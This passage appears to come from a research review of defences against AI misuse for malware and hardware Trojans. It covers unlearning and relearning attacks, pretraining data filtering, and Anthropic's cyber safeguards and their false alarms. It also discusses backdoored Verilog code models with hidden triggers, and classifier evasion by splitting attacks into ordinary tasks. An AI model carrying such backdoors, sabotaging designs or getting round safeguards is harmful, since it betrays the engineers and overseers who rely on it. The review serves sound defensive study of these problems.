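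No unlearning method could easily stop a model from modifying a malicious design that a user gives it from a published paper. The model would be using the same ability that engineers expect it to have, which is to read an unfamiliar design and modify it. To block this, a developer would have to damage the model's ability to learn from what it reads, or rely on refusals and filters.

### Who can exploit each weakness

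The risk depends on how much access a person has to the model. With open weights, anyone can retrain a copy at any learning rate and for as long as they can afford. The developer cannot recall the copies if a new recovery method appears. Recovery may not even be necessary if a version without unlearning is still available, as it is for Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in several of these experiments. A method that increases the retraining needed for recovery from 20 steps to 2,000 would deter casual users, but 2,000 steps still take a small fraction of the compute needed to train a model.

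Customers of a fine-tuning service never receive the weights. They send examples to the provider, which chooses the training settings and can inspect the data, limit the number of steps and test the result before returning access. Defences that only slow retraining are more useful here because the provider controls how much training is done. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a customer who submitted 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were maths problems. After this fine-tuning, 3.7% of the BECON model's answers to malicious requests were harmful, compared with 23.9% for a model with ordinary safety training. The experiment tested refusals rather than the recovery of forgotten knowledge, but a provider could apply the same controls to an unlearned model.

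Ordinary users can only write requests, so they cannot run a relearning test. They can, however, supply missing information, ask the model to reconstruct it, or search for wording that brings out suppressed knowledge. Shankar and colleagues think that suppression can hold against unsophisticated users but not against someone who searches systematically. They would require true forgetting for both hazardous knowledge and backdoors, a standard that no current method reliably meets.

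That standard may be too strict for a poisoned hardware model. The design house that runs the model wants the sabotage removed and has no reason to restore it. The repair must still survive the company's own later fine-tuning, but a method that withstands fine-tuning on harmless Verilog might be good enough even if a determined attacker could defeat it. A saboteur who wants malicious designs does have a reason to restore the ability, and can choose whichever model and budget work best.

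### How much of this applies to malicious code

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions, many of them about biology, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could write working malicious code after relearning.

Wang and colleagues ran no relearning test on the model that had unlearned 835 sabotaged designs, so it is unknown whether SimNPO removed what the model had learned from them or only made it less likely to repeat them. The late rebound in NPO's memorisation score also remains unexplained. Researchers could test for suppression by fine-tuning both the unlearned model and the clean model on harmless Verilog, then simulating the circuits they write and counting the sabotaged ones. If only the unlearned model began to produce sabotaged circuits again, that would show that SimNPO had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

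Even a good result there might not apply to deliberate misuse. Sondej and colleagues avoid benchmarks that first add the unwanted knowledge by fine-tuning, as the hardware experiment did, because such benchmarks may make unlearning look more durable than it is. Knowledge that a model learned in pretraining from public malware or security research could be harder to remove permanently.

Ordinary software has been studied slightly more. Jiang and colleagues gave unlearned models the opening of a forgotten copyrighted file and measured how closely the continuation matched the original. They excluded models that seemed resistant only because they no longer worked properly. This tests whether a user could extract a particular text by prompting, but a model that fails to continue a file could still recover its contents after a few steps of retraining.

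## The case for withholding training or restricting access instead

If brief retraining can bring back what a model has unlearned, a developer might do better never to teach it the material. Supporters of this view want developers to filter dangerous text out of the training data, or to leave out training in attack techniques. Others expect any capable model to be able to produce malware or malicious hardware, and want to control who can use such models. These measures mainly target deliberate misuse, so a design house with a poisoned model needs other defences.

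### Filtering the pretraining data

The best evidence for filtering comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed text related to biological weapons for the others. The models were otherwise designed and trained the same way, so a large difference in what they knew about the subject should come from the filter.

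To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The filter flagged any training document with two or more of these terms, which came to about 8% of the pretraining text. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the last stage, when the model trains on higher-quality text. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

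The filtered models scored no better than chance on hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the list of options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on a dangerous subject, much as RMU does. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of academic knowledge, common sense and language, though none of these tests involved writing code.

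Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores, which suggests that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and not just suppressed.

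The resistance may depend on the attack settings, however. O'Brien and colleagues report one learning rate for these attacks. When Rosati and colleagues tried several, a model trained on filtered data resisted retraining for only 126 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would be smaller for malware, since Chen and colleagues found hundreds of malware-related repositories on GitHub.

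Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the request. They wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the summary of a certain scientific paper. When the request included the summary, the filtered models did well on these questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and information supplied in the request.

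### Whether code could be filtered the same way

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model learns from a small part of its training data, but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. By that reasoning, a filter could remove the details of a particular software weakness but not general programming skill.

Even the precise knowledge attackers use is hard to separate from what defenders need, because both groups read the same sources. A security notice identifies the vulnerable program, which administrators need to know to update it and attackers can use to choose a target. The code of a security fix shows what was wrong as well as how to correct it. A filter based on suspicious words would flag both documents, and a more careful classifier still couldn't separate the harmful use from the legitimate one, because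 both rely on the same text.

The biology experiment suggests how much harmless text a crude filter discards. In the last stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36% of the documents. The classifier then judged about 47% of those harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Discarding the harmless documents did no visible damage in biology, where the general tests hardly depended on that material. The equivalent documents in a code collection would include lessons on writing secure programs, which honest programmers need.

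A narrower filter could drop complete malware and ready-made attack programs but keep security notices and fixes. The model would have no finished examples to copy, though it could still try to assemble an attack from the notices and its general programming skill. To measure the filter's effects, researchers would have to train models with and without it and test both on realistic attacks, ordinary programming and defensive work.

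Hardware Trojans might be easier to filter out of training data, at least when researchers publish them in labelled collections. But removing those collections would also remove examples that could help a model recognise Trojans. And a keyword filter would miss an unlabelled Trojan that replaces an adder with a subtractor.

Filtering the pretraining text would not prevent the poisoning that Rezakhani and colleagues describe, because the attacker adds the malicious designs during fine-tuning. A company that does its own fine-tuning could filter that smaller dataset, but the malicious designs may look like ordinary Verilog.

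### Holding back cyber ability during training

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other abilities. It also reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

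In Anthropic's launch chart, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi also judged the two models similar in cyber ability after reading the system card, where Anthropic publishes its safety tests.

Better coding with no gain on CyberGym is weak evidence that the effort worked to some extent. Anthropic did not describe its method in the announcement or publish scores for a version trained without it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the CyberGym score would otherwise have risen. The model also still scored 73.1%, so it retains most of the measured ability.

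For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic took a simpler approach and left out training aimed at cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. The table compares the two releases.

| Model | What Anthropic did in training | Coding | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Tried to reduce cyber ability | Better than Opus 4.6 | About the same as Opus 4.6 |
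| Opus 5 | Left out training aimed at cyber tasks | Substantially better than Opus 4.8 | Better than Opus 4.8, below Mythos 5 |

Opus 5's cyber ability improved without targeted training, which supports the view that most misuse ability is ordinary coding skill. But SecurityWeek reported that although Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, it was well behind at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

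If withholding training caused this gap, the result would be useful, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities more than they need to exploit them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it partly to the missing training.

Another explanation is that Mythos 5 is the more capable model overall. Anthropic says the earlier Mythos Preview became good at attacks without explicit training in them, so leaving out such training is not enough to prevent the ability. A fair test would compare two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in their cyber training.

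### Controlling who can use the ability

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also screen users' requests. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to use the model for work such as testing a client's defences. *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes the programme as open to organisations whose work may trigger the safeguards.

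Anthropic later built two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5, but it automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

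Passing a request to a weaker model disrupts honest users less than refusing it, because they still get an answer, but dishonest users get one too. CyberScoop describes Opus 4.8's cyber abilities as impressive, though not unique. On a test of writing attack programs, Opus 4.8 averaged 5 points out of 16 and Mythos Preview averaged nearly 10, so the restriction removes much of the stronger model's advantage but leaves considerable skill available.

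With Opus 5, Anthropic began letting every user ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block searching for them in compiled programs, a practice Anthropic says is more commonly used for attacks. They also block writing attack programs and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission.

The distinction makes sense for commercial software, because the maker has the source code and an outsider usually has only the compiled program. It helps less with open-source software, where an attacker can read the same code as the maintainers. Enforcing it also blocks some defensive work, such as checking an old program whose source code the owner has lost.

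False alarms can be the largest drawback because legitimate requests greatly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and only 2% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on Fable 5 would frustrate some users and said it aimed to reduce false alarms after launch.

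Verification reduces this burden for people who can prove what they do. It probably works better for an established security company than for a student or an amateur who finds bugs. A verified user can also misuse the model or lose control of an account. A classifier that checks each request separately may miss an attack that the user has divided into ordinary programming tasks.

Classifiers and user verification don't protect against a poisoned hardware model. An engineer who asks it for an adder is a legitimate user with a legitimate request, so neither safeguard would block it. The design house may also run the model on its own machines, where no outside provider sees the requests.

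### Models that anyone can download

Access limits work only while the company keeps control of the model. Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without a classifier and fine-tune it to stop refusing. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Those estimates cover general ability and date from 2024, so the lag on cyber tasks today may differ.

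A lag of that size can still matter when abilities grow quickly. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks, a lag of six months would mean that open models could complete only tasks shorter by a factor of

$$2^{6/4.7}\approx 2.4,$$

and with a lag of twelve months the factor would be about 5.9. Open models would reach the same level later, so restricting the strongest closed models delays broad access to an ability without preventing it.

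Defenders can use the delay to fix software before attackers have equally good tools. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative, which Epoch AI puts at more than $100 million, to secure critical software. The delay is shorter if a competitor sells a similar model with fewer restrictions.

Limits on the strongest models may matter less for malicious hardware, because researchers have already produced sabotaged Verilog with open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. But a saboteur who wants help with a difficult Trojan in a large commercial chip would have more reason to want a stronger model.

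Filtering is the only measure here that still has some effect after a developer publishes the weights, because every copy lacks the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it for open models for this reason. It protects the public only to the extent that the developers of the best open models adopt it, since users can always choose an unfiltered model.

### Guarding a poisoned model while it writes

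A design house that suspects its model is poisoned can intervene while the model generates a circuit. The method in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* relies on a guess that attackers probably put the cue for sabotage in wording that does not affect what the circuit must do, such as a remark about style. A cue that changed the circuit's function would be more likely to make the design fail its tests.

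A small language model therefore strips each request down to its functional requirements. At every step, the code model scores the possible next tokens twice, once for the full request and once for the stripped one. The method combines the two sets of scores:

$$s = s_{\text{stripped}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{stripped}}).$$

$D$ is the average difference between the two sets over the whole vocabulary, and $\beta$ is normally 1.5. If $D$ is 0.1, the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence, so harmless remarks about style still affect the output. If $D$ is 2, it keeps only 5%, and the model mostly follows the stripped request.

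The researchers poisoned three models with three kinds of cue and tested them on VerilogEval. The table gives averages over the three attacks. An attack counted as successful if the generated design contained the planted sabotage.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Pass@1, clean model | Pass@1, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 3.1% | 35.3% | 44.2% |
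| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 86.5% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 92.1% | 3.4% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The average success rate with the defence was 2.16% on VerilogEval and 1.39% on a second benchmark, ResBench. The ResBench figure is slightly too low because its CodeLlama results match those for a stronger setting of $\beta$. With the normal setting for all three models, the average is about 2.6%.

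CodeLlama's large gain in correctness is also doubtful. VerilogEval has 156 problems, but the model's scores with the defence only correspond to whole numbers of problems if the total is 132 or 84. If the researchers left some problems out, the remaining ones may have been easier. For the other two models, Pass@1 with the defence was within about 1.3 percentage points of the same poisoned model's score without it, so the defence seems to do little harm to performance on legitimate tasks.

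The paper also includes a proof that no attacker can shift a token's score by more than $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25, once the defence is running. The proof assumes that $D$ is as large as the attacker's shift. But $D$ is an average over the vocabulary, so a shift confined to one token hardly changes it. With 32,000 tokens, a shift of 10 on a single token gives a $D$ of only 0.06, and 92% of the shift remains. The good results therefore depend on how these poisoned models behaved, and the proof does not guarantee them.

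An attacker who knew about the defence might place the cue in the functional requirements, where the small model would keep it. The researchers acknowledge this and tried an extreme remedy on Qwen, relying mostly on the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. That stopped every attack but lowered Pass@1 from 46% to 17%, because circuits with the same inputs and outputs can do quite different things. The tests also covered only one form of sabotage, so they do not show whether the defence would prevent a slow adder.

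### Repairing a poisoned model with clean designs

RTLGuard, the method by Rezakhani and colleagues, changes the suspect model itself. The company first fine-tunes a small model it trusts on 5,000 clean pairs of specifications and designs. This "teacher" then guides the repair of the suspect model, which trains for one epoch to lower

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}.$$

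The first term is the ordinary loss on clean designs. The second is lower when the suspect model's probabilities are similar to the teacher's, and the third is lower when the two models' internal activations correspond. Training changes only a small set of added parameters. The company does not need to know the cue or have any malicious examples.

Rezakhani and colleagues poisoned four models and repaired each with teacher models of different sizes. The table shows the best result for each poisoned model. Attack success is how often the model produced a Trojan in response to 100 requests containing a cue, as judged by another language model.

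| Model | Pass@1 before poisoning | Pass@1 poisoned | Pass@1 repaired | Attack success, poisoned | Attack success, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.1% | 19.2% | 45.5% | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.7% | 17.9% | 43.6% | 94% | 18% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57.1% | 29.5% | 31.4% | 68% | 16% |
| Code Llama 13B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 93% | 18% |

Three of the models ended up better at Verilog than before the poisoning, probably because the repair also gave them more Verilog training. CodeV-R1, which already specialised in Verilog, recovered only about 2 of the 28 points it had lost. So RTLGuard can remove most of the sabotage from a specialised model and still leave it much less useful than the original.

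A remaining success rate of 16% is high for a product whose wiring nobody can correct later. Most of the Trojans that survived changed what the circuit does. Those that leaked information, slowed the circuit or made it stop working were easier to remove. In another test on Qwen 7B, a different way of adding the trainable parameters lowered the rate to 9%.

Much of the improvement came from training on clean designs, which even without a teacher lowered attack success on Qwen 7B from 91% to 30% and raised Pass@1 to 31.4%. Adding the teacher lowered attack success to 16% and raised Pass@1 to 45.5%. A company with a few thousand trustworthy designs could therefore get much of this improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, at least against this kind of poisoning.

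The poisoning was unusually heavy, however. Trojans made up 80% of the fine-tuning set, compared with 4% to 5% in the work by Mankali and colleagues, and the poisoned models lost between 40% and 57% of their Pass@1 scores. A company might notice such a decline before using the model. It is therefore important for design houses to know whether RTLGuard works as well on a model that still passes its tests.

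Rezakhani and colleagues argue for RTLGuard partly by claiming that unlearning degrades the correctness and synthesis quality of RTL. They make this claim in a comparison of methods, but they did not run any of the standard unlearning methods, such as SimNPO or RMU. They also did not publish a measure of synthesis quality for RTLGuard.

Rezakhani and colleagues came closest to testing unlearning when they tried Selective Amnesia, an existing method for removing backdoors. On Qwen 7B, it lowered attack success to 22% and left Pass@1 at 29.5%. That Pass@1 score is well below RTLGuard's 45.5%, but it is above the poisoned model's 19.2% and less than 3 points below the original model's score. Even this result is poor support for the claim that unlearning ruins RTL, and Wang and colleagues found that the damage varied from slight to almost total depending on the method. Rezakhani and colleagues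 already had the forget set needed for a direct comparison, because they had generated the 8,000 Trojan examples themselves.
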